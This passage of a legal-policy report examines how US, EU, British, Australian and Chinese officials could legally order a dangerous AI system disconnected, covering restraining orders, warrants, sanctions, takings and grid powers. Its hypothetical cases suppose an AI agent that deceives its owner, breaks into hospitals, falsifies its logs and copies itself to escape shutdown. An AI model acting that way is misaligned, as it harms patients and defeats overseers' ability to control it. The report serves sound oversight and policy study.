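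Officials must then agree that the situation meets the legal trigger. This took days even in aviation, where the regulator has clear authority and the danger is obvious. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, the second in five months. As Perez recounts, China grounded the model the next day, Europe's regulator followed on March 12, and the US regulator on March 13. If an AI falsified its logs, officials would have much less evidence than regulators had after the two crashes.

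An agency can draft and sign an order quickly if it has done so before. Serving the order on one company takes an email and a confirming phone call, but an order to disconnect a building from the internet must reach every carrier serving it. Once served, a cloud provider can close an account in minutes, while a data centre with full diesel tanks can run for days without grid power.

The table shows how long past orders took. Waledac was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had hijacked.

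| Power | Order | Alarm or request to order | Order to effect | First court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Anthropic's models, June 2026 | About a day | Under 5 hours | None known; withdrawn after 18 days |
| Sanctions | WeChat, August 2020 | Unclear | 45 days, set by the order | About 6 weeks; blocked before it took effect |
| Sanctions | Tornado Cash, August 2022 | About 4 months after the Ronin theft came to light | Same day at firms that obeyed | About 12 months, for the Treasury; reversed after 27 |
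| Defense Production Act | Mask exports, April 2020 | 4 days from the president's instruction | At once | None known |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Radio and priority order, December 1941 | 3 days | Unclear | None known |
| Section 202(c) | Texas grid, February 2021 | Same day | At once | None known |
| Section 202(c) | Campbell coal plant, May 2025 | No sudden alarm | At once | Almost 16 months |
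| Section 215A | Never used | – | – | – |
| Court order | Waledac botnet, February 2010 | Same day as the lawsuit | About 3 days | The order was itself a ruling |

In the urgent cases, officials needed between a few hours and four days to produce an order. An unfamiliar kind of order would probably take longer, because most of these figures come from powers that officials already knew how to use. Lawyers would argue more over a first order under section 215A or a first closure of internet cables.

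### Temporary restraining orders

A temporary restraining order is a short-term emergency order from a judge. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. After a hearing, the judge may replace it with a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case.

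The plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without an order, and that fairness and the public interest favour one. The Supreme Court has held that a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough, as Perez notes. An attack in progress can meet this test. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that the operators of the BadBox 2.0 botnet threatened the security of the internet, including Google's own platforms.

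Botnet cases are the best precedents for stopping a rogue agent. Microsoft sued Waledac's unknown operators on February 22, 2010, and a federal judge in Virginia ordered 277 internet domains cut off the same day. In April 2011 the Justice Department went further against a botnet called Coreflood, using a statute that allows injunctions against continuing fraud. A judge in Connecticut let the government replace the criminals' servers with its own and send infected computers a command that stopped the malicious program.

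In Case B, where an agent runs on rented American capacity, a hacked hospital could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows injunctions as well as damages once losses reach $5,000 in a year. The host or model provider could sue over misuse of its service, as Microsoft did against a group that included a man apparently living in Iran. A New York judge has barred an alleged Chinese fraud ring from using Google's Gemini and other AI tools, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. Federal agencies can seek orders in secret. In *Federal Trade Commission v. GM Universeapps Ltd* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a sealed restraining order and froze the company's assets without warning it.

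Suits against AI development in general are much harder to win. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five leading AI companies in San Francisco, alleging that the companies were creating a public nuisance. The nonprofits want an immediate ban on systems more capable than the companies' current best, according to Nagle in *Just the Docs*. Neither court is known to have ruled. The nonprofits must persuade a judge that harm from future systems is likely, and even a complete victory would leave today's models running.

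The federal government would have a better chance in Case A, where a US developer refuses to stop a model that is helping users break into banks. The Supreme Court held in *In re Debs* (1895) that the government could obtain an injunction against a railway strike without a specific statute, because the strike obstructed the mail and interstate commerce. Lawyers still argue about how far that decision extends. But if a judge issued an order, executives who disobeyed it could go to jail for contempt, and federal marshals could enforce it at the site.

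Like an order under the proposed FRONTIER Act, an injunction binds the defendants and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Plaintiffs who want the host to act should still sue it directly. The defendant must also control the machines running the model. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is inside the government's secure systems. The government did not rebut this, according to the law firm Jones Walker. An order to Anthropic would therefore not stop those copies.

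Defendants who leave software running can still violate a court order. In a trade-secrets case in July 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that a former employee and his company had violated a restraining order by continuing to operate AI agents, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The customer in Case B would have to turn the agent off, not just stop giving it instructions.

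Judges can refuse requests equally fast. In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), a Vermont Superior Court judge took one day to reject a man's emergency motions to stop OpenAI from altering its model. On July 29, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sought a restraining order against a Minnesota law and lost within two days, according to Techdirt's *preliminary injunction*. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested to the judge that the harm was not immediate. A judge could refuse officials an emergency order for the same reason if they had known about a dangerous model for months.

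Contested cases take longer. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation on March 9, 2026, and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, on March 26, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. That delay would be far too long for stopping an agent that can move. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) identifies delay as the main weakness of the court route, since the agent might copy itself elsewhere while lawyers seek a disconnection order.

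### Warrants and the All Writs Act

A warrant is often quicker than a lawsuit. Federal agents can ask a magistrate judge by phone for permission to seize property used in a crime, and the owner hears about it only when the agents arrive. They must show probable cause, a lower standard than proof at trial.

Investigators can already use warrants to seize rented servers, and a server rented by an AI agent is similar property. In March 2026 they used warrants to seize domains and virtual servers behind four botnets that had compromised more than three million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Since 2016 one judge has also been able to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more federal districts, which would help if the agent had spread.

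Warrants are less effective when no central server exists. Computers infected with the Sality malware passed commands directly to one another. To disrupt that botnet, the U.S. Justice Department combined domain seizures with foreign police work and a technical operation by the security company CrowdStrike. Stopping copies of an AI agent that coordinated the same way would require a similar effort.

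A warrant also requires a crime, and most computer crimes require a person who acted intentionally. If the agent in Case B deceived its owner and broke into hospitals on its own, it is unclear who committed the offence. Prosecutors could investigate whether the owner knew more than he admitted, and that suspicion might be enough for a warrant. The case would be much easier if he kept the agent running after they had warned him. In Case A, refusing to stop a lawful product isn't a crime unless the developer is knowingly helping criminals.

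Agents with a warrant may still need help from the host's engineers. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The Supreme Court relied on it in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977) to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The company was closely connected to the matter, the burden was small, and the FBI had no other practical method. A judge could similarly order a colocation operator to unplug a tenant's machines, which its technicians do routinely.

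Officials cannot use the All Writs Act to start a case. They need a warrant, lawsuit or other proceeding for the writ to support. *The Courts of Appeals’ Unlawful Injunctions* (Pleters, 2026) argues that the Act allows only ancillary orders that protect a court's jurisdiction. The paper is about appeals courts, but the limit applies here too, so officials could not use the Act to fill the gaps in the Federal Power Act.

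### Taking control without a statute

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman cited no statute that authorised the seizure. A trial judge ruled against him on April 29, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while it appealed. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

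Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Closing a cable under section 706 during a war would fall into the strongest category. Seizing a developer's data centre in peacetime would probably fall into the weakest, because Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expire.

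A court can stop a seizure under *Youngstown*, but perhaps not soon enough. In that case, the government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks. The steel companies got back working mills, but an AI developer might get back machines from which officials had deleted the model. A judge who understood this might act faster, or at least forbid deletion while the case continued. The government's best reply is that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. This argument is serious if a foreign army's AI is disabling power stations, but weak in Case A.

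An agency that loses in court over an AI cut-off could try issuing a similar order in its place. The Interior Department did this after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, when it halted deepwater drilling for six months. As Perez describes, a judge blocked this "blanket moratorium" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew its order and issued another to the same effect. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because the injunction covered only the original order.

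### Hearings after the fact

The Constitution's due process clause normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In 1908, the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry before any hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days.

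Due process would therefore rarely prevent or delay an urgent cut-off, but a long one would be hard to defend if officials gave no reasons and offered no prompt hearing. The letter to Anthropic was unexplained and open-ended, and it would probably have troubled a court more in its third month than on its first night.

The Treasury may need a warrant before it freezes an American organisation's assets. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury should have got one before freezing the assets of an Oregon charity. The court also found that the Treasury had given the charity too little explanation, but it let the sanctions stand. The same court covers California, where many leading AI developers are based. Getting a warrant might take a few hours, and officials could argue that an attack in progress left no time for one.

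### Compensation

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A claim for payment ordinarily leads only to damages and does not stop the order. Large claims generally go to a specialised federal court, where they can take years.

Many companies ordered to cut off AI would get no compensation. The owners of gold mines that the War Production Board closed in 1942 sued for compensation, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Officials had forbidden them to mine but had not taken possession of the mines. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had taken over a coal mine to avert a strike, and it had to pay for losses from operating it. The government has more legal power to order a data centre switched off than to install federal managers there. The order would also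 cost it less, because it resembles the gold-mine closure, while installing managers resembles the coal-mine seizure.

### Code, model output and free speech

Free-speech claims can block an order before it takes effect, as they did for WeChat. How well they would work for an AI depends on what officials are trying to stop.

Computer code can be protected speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked films, because the order addressed what the program did. A similar order against running a model that breaks into networks would probably survive a free-speech challenge. A ban on publishing research about the model would be more likely to fail. Whether a chatbot's output is speech is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.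 Users could still claim a right to receive the information.

The government would probably rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York had closed an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, and the Supreme Court saw no free-speech problem, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. That case is similar to cutting off an agent because it steals passwords, but not to cutting off a popular chatbot because of its answers.

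A court can also order a cut-off that affects the speech of someone who is not a party to the case. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to block a mentally ill and dangerous user from ChatGPT for three weeks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) points out that the user could not assert his own rights because he was not a party. A customer whose host receives a cut-off order would be in the same position unless someone told them about the order in time to object.

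A court can also block an otherwise lawful order because of the government's motive. Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon partly because she saw "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Officials cannot avoid this limit by pressuring a supplier instead, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not coerce firms into dropping a customer to punish its views.

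### Why firms obey, and when they refuse

Suppliers often give in to pressure that has no legal force. In June 2015 a sheriff in Chicago wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements. Both companies stopped within about two days. In November an appeals court barred him from continuing the pressure. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 was similar, and Perez describes the company as "complying under protest".

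A supplier has little reason to challenge an order to cut off one customer. Complying means losing that customer's fees, but defying the order could lead to criminal charges, bad publicity if the AI then hurts someone, and trouble with officials who buy from the supplier or regulate it. Some statutes, including the Defense Production Act, also protect firms that comply from being sued. A company without such protection may hope to get it later. In 2008, Congress granted immunity to telephone companies that faced dozens of lawsuits for assisting warrantless surveillance after the September 2001 attacks.

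Firms are more likely to refuse when an order threatens their own business. In February 2016 a magistrate judge used the All Writs Act to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused because it thought the software would endanger all its customers. It used the weeks before the hearing to argue its case, and the government dropped the request on March 28 after finding another way in. A cloud company might also refuse if officials told it to shut down a whole region or build a permanent remote off switch. It would have less reason to resist an order to suspend one account.

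Conflicting orders are another reason for a host to hesitate. On April 15, 2025, a federal judge barred Citibank from acting on the Environmental Protection Agency's termination of climate grants and ordered the bank to keep paying them out. The agency and the bank appealed the next day, and the appeals court immediately suspended part of the payment order, according to Columbia Law School. A host in a dispute like this should prefer steps it can reverse, such as disconnecting a machine without erasing it.

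### Customers who lose service

A business that loses its cloud service because of a cut-off order would usually recover little from the provider. Large cloud contracts typically let the provider suspend an account that creates a security or legal risk, excuse failures that government orders cause, and cap damages at roughly a year's fees. If a contract has no clause covering government orders, contract law often still excuses a provider that complies in good faith, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The provider may lose that defence if it invited the order or made no reasonable effort to avoid it.

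Suing the government is no easier, because the Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over officials' policy judgements, even when they abuse their discretion. A hospital that lost its records system because officials named the wrong building might therefore have no good claim against anyone. Its patients could still sue it, so the hospital has a strong reason to arrange a backup.

Some customers may respond by running AI on their own premises, which would protect them from an order aimed at somebody else in a shared data centre. But *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article from the British industry group NEPIC, points out that such systems are harder to switch off remotely. If many businesses moved their AI in-house, officials would have more buildings to find and more owners to serve with orders in the next emergency.

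## Powers in the European Union, with Britain and Australia compared

No European Union official can simply order a data centre switched off. The EU's treaties let it regulate the single market and adopt sanctions, but they leave national security to the 27 member states, which also keep the police and most emergency powers. The EU can therefore ban an AI product from sale throughout its territory, but national or regional authorities decide whether anyone may enter a data centre and shut down its machines.

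An EU regulation binds firms directly from the day it takes effect, while a directive only tells member states what their own laws must achieve. Member states often pass those laws late.

### Stopping an AI under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 treats AI mainly as a product that has to be safe. National market surveillance authorities, which also order recalls of unsafe toys and appliances, enforce much of it. The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out their main power to stop an AI system. If an authority has good reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company ignores this instruction, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market,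 and the Commission and other member states then have three months to object.

An authority could move much faster than that in an emergency. Fifteen working days is a maximum, so the authority could set a deadline of one day. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs product checks generally, normally gives a company at least ten working days to be heard first, but an authority can postpone the hearing in urgent cases. The authority can also require the company to destroy a product or render it inoperable. The evaluation would probably take longest, particularly if the AI was falsifying its logs.

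The condition for using the power is a bigger problem than the speed, because a system must usually break the Act as well as be dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 82* page describes an exception for "high-risk" systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. But high-risk is a legal category for uses such as recruitment and medical devices, and a hacking agent does not obviously belong to it. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so Article 82 may have little use until those dates. The delay also affects the Act's requirement, which Perez quotes, that people overseeing a high-risk system have a "stop" button or something similar.

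To stop an attack on hospitals, an authority might have to rely on a lesser breach. The Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, and Article 79 lists a breach of the transparency rules among its grounds. An extortion agent that poses as a human consultant could fall under this ground, which might be the easiest to prove.

Article 79 orders go to an "operator", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* defines as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A cloud company that only rents out machines is none of these, and neither is a carrier or utility. The 2019 regulation contains one way to reach them. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, an authority can demand the removal of content from an "online interface", and if nobody complies, it can require online service providers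 to restrict access to that interface. EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's law database, defines an online interface as software, such as a website or app, that gives end users access to a company's products. That would cover a chatbot's website, but probably not an agent that works through stolen passwords, because such an agent offers no product to end users.

### The Commission's own powers over AI

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had sole authority over some AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. With some exceptions, these are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and AI within the largest online platforms. The amending text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the Office the powers of national authorities, including the power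 to restrict access to an online interface. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company obeys.

AI Office inspectors can enter a company's premises, with help from national police if someone obstructs them. They can seal the building only for as long as the inspection requires, so they could not lawfully use a seal to force a shutdown. The AI Office's exclusive competence over certain systems could also cause delay, because a national authority that suspects a problem with one of them has to refer it to the AI Office, which may take up to four months to say whether it will act.

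Under separate rules for models, the European Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to its *Article 93* page. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, adds a faster power. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the European Commission can order interim measures against a model provider before opening formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This is probably the quickest EU-level power over a leading model, but its legal basis could be challenged. The Commission made the regulation under two articles of the Act on how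 to conduct evaluations and proceedings for fines, and a developer could argue that procedural rules cannot create a new power to ban.

All these powers concern the European market. A developer that lost access to it could block European customers and keep serving everyone else, much as a defiant American developer could have done under the June 2026 export order. A developer with machines in Europe might even keep them running for customers abroad.

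The fastest European stop of a major AI service came under data protection law. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day and restored the service on April 28, after making changes. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an authority can also ban processing by a "processor", a company that handles personal data on someone else's behalf, as cloud providers usually do. If an AI agent were keeping stolen patient records on rented servers, an authority could probably order the host to stop processing them, and the host might find it simplest to suspend the whole account. A colocation operator is a less likely target because it normally does not handle the data.

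### The order to block RT and Sputnik

EU sanctions come closest to a cut-off order that binds every firm in the EU at once. The Council, in which national governments vote, must first unanimously adopt a foreign-policy decision. It then carries out that decision through a directly binding regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

Governments can do both within days when they agree. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and on March 1 the Council banned the Russian state media outlets RT and Sputnik. The order, reproduced in the General Court of the European Union's *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025), forbade "operators" to broadcast the outlets' content or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to broadcasting it, and it named cable, satellite and internet service providers among the means of transmission. It also suspended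 the outlets' distribution contracts. The Council did not have to name or write to any of the network companies it bound. A regulation with similar wording about hosting and computing could forbid every European supplier to serve a listed AI company.

However, the Council needs a foreign-policy reason. In 2022 it relied on Russia's control of the outlets and the threat that their propaganda posed to public order and security in the EU. RT France was a French company, so being based in the EU does not protect a firm that a foreign state controls. But Article 215 would be a poor basis for shutting down a European developer with no foreign connection, and IEEPA has much the same limit in the United States.

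The need for unanimity can also make sanctions slow. The EU has had a standing sanctions programme for cyberattacks since 2019, covering attacks that originate or use infrastructure outside the EU. The Council imposed the first sanctions under it in July 2020, partly for the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017.

RT France sued over the ban on RT, and the courts upheld it fairly quickly. On March 30, 2022, the General Court's president refused to suspend the ban. The full ruling followed on July 27, under an expedited procedure that the court's Grand Chamber had never used before, according to European Sources Online's *CJEU Case T-125/22*. The judges accepted that the Council could limit the company's freedom of expression. They also found the ban foreseeable, given the importance of audiovisual media and the outlets' support for the invasion, according to the Court of Justice of the European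 Union's *Press Release No 132/22* (2022).

Three Dutch internet providers brought the case that matters more for infrastructure firms. They sued on May 24, 2022, and lost on March 26, 2025, and the order bound them throughout. The General Court said it could not review the foreign-policy decision, which did not name the providers, but could fully review the regulation. The providers argued that the Council had exceeded its powers and that, as neutral carriers, they had a right to pass on information. EU Law Live's *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda* (2025) explains that the judges presumed such a right might exist and found the limit on it lawful and proportionate. A carrier ordered to disconnect an AI company would therefore have difficulty relying on its neutrality.

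Compliance with the ban was poor. More than four months after it began, Europeans could still read RT's articles on mirror sites (copies at other addresses), according to Euronews (2022). For *Holding the line* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, tested 58 web domains of banned outlets on the three largest internet providers in each of six countries. Providers blocked the domain in only 247 of the 1,044 tests. The German providers each blocked between 25 and 33 domains. In Italy, one provider blocked more than two-thirds of them and the other two blocked none.

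One problem was that the EU had banned organisations without publishing a list of their domains, so each provider had to work out what to block. National law caused problems too. Slovakia's security authority had a temporary power to block websites, but it expired in September 2022, and in 2025 every domain tested there was accessible.

The usual method of blocking was also easy to get around. The providers mostly changed the directory that translates a website's name into a numerical internet address, so a customer who used another company's directory could still get through. In one German example, researchers sent five requests for a banned site without specifying which directory should answer. Three were blocked, but two went to a Russian company's directory and succeeded. An AI agent that already had the numerical addresses would not need a directory, so an order to cut it off would have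 to specify the addresses or cables to block.

Some of these failures would matter less in disconnecting a single data centre. The RT ban required hundreds of network companies to stop millions of people from reading websites that kept changing their domain names. Only a few carriers serve any one data centre, and officials can check within minutes whether each has disconnected it.

### Crisis laws for platforms, chips and electricity

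The EU has several other emergency laws, but most of them secure supplies of something.

| Law | Trigger | Who can be ordered | What they can be made to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, crisis mechanism | A serious threat to public security or health across much of the EU | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Assess their part in the threat and choose measures to limit it |
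| NIS2 Directive | A cybersecurity failing or incident | Cloud, data-centre, network and energy companies, among others | Follow binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident |
| Chips Act | A severe chip shortage, which the Council must declare | Mainly chip factories with a special EU status or public subsidies | Fill priority orders |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | A crisis in the single market, which the Council must declare | Suppliers of goods and services needed in the crisis | Consider priority requests, which they may decline |
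| Grid code on emergency and restoration | An emergency on the electricity grid | Distribution companies and large customers | Disconnect demand |

Only the NIS2 Directive and the grid code could plausibly support an order to disconnect something. The Digital Services Act's crisis mechanism leaves the choice of measures to the platform, so the Commission could not use it to dictate a shutdown. The mechanism lasts for three months, with one possible extension. ChatGPT's search feature would meet its size threshold, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of the feature in 2025.

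Another part of the same Act lets a national regulator ask a judge to restrict access to an online service for four weeks. The service must have persistently broken the Act and caused serious harm, and the breach must involve a crime that threatens life or safety. The regulator must first allow at least two weeks for comments, so the power is almost useless in an emergency.

NIS2 is more promising because it covers cloud companies and colocation operators directly. A national authority can give them binding instructions, and can skip the usual consultation if waiting would hamper the response to an incident. But the directive concerns the security of a firm's own systems and services. If a customer's AI agent attacks hospitals while the host's machines work normally, the host could argue that the incident is at the hospitals. The authority would need evidence that the agent had also compromised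 the host, or that the host was failing to manage an obvious risk. The directive also isn't meant to cover a data centre that a company runs only for its own purposes.

Under NIS2, cloud and data-centre companies fall under the jurisdiction of the country where they mainly make their cybersecurity decisions. The Irish authority would normally take the lead on servers in Germany that belong to a company with its European headquarters in Ireland.

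The grid code goes further than section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act because it expressly authorises disconnection. Transmission operators can have demand cut off manually to stop a grid emergency from spreading or getting worse. A related code requires newer customers connected directly to the transmission network to have equipment for remote disconnection. As in Texas, though, the equipment is meant to protect the grid, so operators could lawfully use it against an AI only if the AI threatened the grid.

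The chip and single-market laws work like the priority orders in the US Defense Production Act, and could at most delay a developer's purchases. European factories make few of the most advanced AI chips, so even a Chips Act order that succeeded would hardly affect a large AI data centre.

Article 122 of the same treaty also gives the Council a general economic emergency power, which it can use by majority vote without the European Parliament's approval. In October 2022, about three weeks after the Commission proposed the measure, the Council used this power to make member states cut electricity use at peak hours by at least 5 per cent, leaving each government to choose how. A future energy crisis could justify limits on data centres, but the treaty describes measures suited to the "economic situation", so the power applies much more clearly to a shortage than to a dangerous AI system.

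### Case B in Frankfurt

Suppose the agent in Case B runs on rented servers in Frankfurt, one of Europe's largest data-centre hubs, and is breaking into German hospitals' computer systems. No foreign party is known to be involved, so sanctions are unavailable. An AI Act evaluation would take too long. German officials could act soonest, and many of them would work for the state of Hesse.

The police would start by telling the hosting company about the illegal material. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that customers store on its servers, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the material and does not act quickly. A call from the police would therefore give a cloud provider a strong reason to suspend the account. The position of a colocation operator is less clear because it may not count as a hosting service.

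If the host refused, the police could turn to Hesse's public-safety law. It lets them take necessary measures to avert a concrete danger without proving a crime, a foreign connection or anyone's intent, so they would avoid the difficulty over intent that American prosecutors would face. The police can give orders to whoever caused the danger or controls the object it comes from. A cloud company controls its own servers, so it would probably qualify. When nothing else will work against a present and serious danger, the police can also give orders to an uninvolved party, such as a carrier or utility, which can then claim compensation.

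An urgent police order takes effect immediately. The host could ask an administrative court to suspend it, but would have to comply while the judge decided. The order must be proportionate, which would favour isolating the agent's servers over cutting power to a building shared with other tenants. Such an order against an AI system would be new, and a judge would want evidence that the police had identified the right machines.

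If the agent keeps sending out attacks, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, can also order telecommunications companies with more than 100,000 customers to restrict or redirect harmful traffic that seriously threatens critical systems, including those of large hospitals. It could not give such an order to a small specialist carrier.

In September 2019, German police forcibly shut down the "Cyberbunker", a data centre in a former military bunker in Rhineland-Palatinate that hosted criminal marketplaces. About 650 officers took part, and police seized hundreds of servers. The operation followed years of criminal investigation, and police would not have that long to stop an AI agent that can copy itself.

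The police in Hesse have no authority outside their own state, and German authorities generally have none in France or Ireland. If the agent had rented more servers in Paris and Dublin, officials there would have to issue separate orders under their own laws, which differ considerably. The Dutch government, for example, used a national law for its order concerning the chipmaker Nexperia.

### Britain

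Britain has the broadest emergency power in this comparison, although no government is known to have used it. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption of health services, communications, or the supply of energy or money.

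These regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could. The 2004 Act specifically allows them to provide for requisitioning, confiscating and destroying property, with or without compensation. Ministers could therefore order a cloud provider, carrier or utility to cut off an AI, or put their own people in charge of a data centre, even if everyone involved was British.

The serious damage must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must also be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would risk serious damage, so an order could be ready within hours. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make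 new ones. Courts can strike them down, including for breaches of human rights. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months, so ministers would probably rely on physical control of the site against a determined developer.

In Case A, a developer's refusal to stop would not meet the test by itself. A model that was helping users disable banks might meet it, because it would threaten the supply of money. In Case B, an agent that was shutting down hospitals would easily meet the test, but ministers would have to show that the police and courts could not act in time.

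Ministers also have a narrower power over networks. Under the Communications Act 2003, to protect public safety or national security, they can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide communications services. Unlike the American power over wire communications, this power does not require a war or the threat of one. It would probably cover restrictions on a carrier's service to a single data centre.

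As introduced in November 2025, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses them only for its own computing. Ministers could direct a regulated company to act against a cyber threat to national security, and the government said this could include isolating high-risk systems. That version of the bill had no separate power to shut down a data centre because of the AI running there. It would still help in an emergency, because officials would already know who operates each large site and could give that company an order without declaring a national emergency.

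### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 deals with the situation in Case B more directly than any of the EU laws. Amendments in 2021 let the home affairs minister authorise government intervention when a cyber incident is affecting critical infrastructure or will soon affect it. The minister can do this only if there is a material risk of serious harm to the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

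The minister can authorise officials to demand information from a company, direct it to do something specific, or ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, to intervene. Intervention can include altering data or disconnecting machines. Before authorising a direction, the minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident properly, and that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. The prime minister and the defence minister must also agree to any intervention by the cyber agency. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days.

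The Act covers the data storage and processing sector. The minister can authorise a direction about the asset under attack or about another asset in a covered sector. If an agent on rented servers were attacking hospitals, officials could therefore probably direct the hosting company to disconnect it, even if the company's own systems were unharmed. It is doubtful whether NIS2 would allow a direction to a host that was itself unharmed.

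Disobeying a direction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A company that complies in good faith is protected from liability. The minister must normally consult the company first, but can skip this if the delay would frustrate the response. The usual statute on court review does not apply, but a company can still ask a court to rule that the minister exceeded his powers.

The Act would be harder to use in Case A. It defines a "cyber security incident" mainly in terms of unauthorised access to computers and interference with them, and a model that its developer runs as intended may not cause one. If the model's users were breaking into banks, those break-ins would count as incidents, and officials could try to direct the developer's data centre to stop supporting them. No minister is known to have used the power to direct a company or send in the cyber agency, so nobody has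 tested how far a court would let officials go against a company that was not itself under attack.

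## Powers in China

Chinese officials could probably cut off an AI inside their own country faster than American or European officials could. Several Chinese laws let them restrict networks, stop the use of equipment or control electricity without showing a foreign threat or asking a judge first. State companies also run the grids and the main carriers, so the government may not need to invoke a law. But the AI rules that Perez surveyed, including China's, do not cover servers, chips or power, so Chinese officials too would have to adapt powers written for other emergencies.

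### Triggers, authorities and addressees

The State Council is China's cabinet. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) acts for the national legislature between its annual sessions.

| Power | Trigger | Who authorises it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, article 60: restrict network communications in a region | A need to protect national security or public order, or to handle a major public-security incident | State Council | Not named; in practice the carriers |
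| Cybersecurity Law, article 57: stop an incident from spreading | A cybersecurity incident | Not specified | Network operators |
| Emergency Response Law, article 73: halt the use of equipment or harmful business activity | A natural disaster, accident or public-health emergency | The government leading the response | Firms in the affected area |
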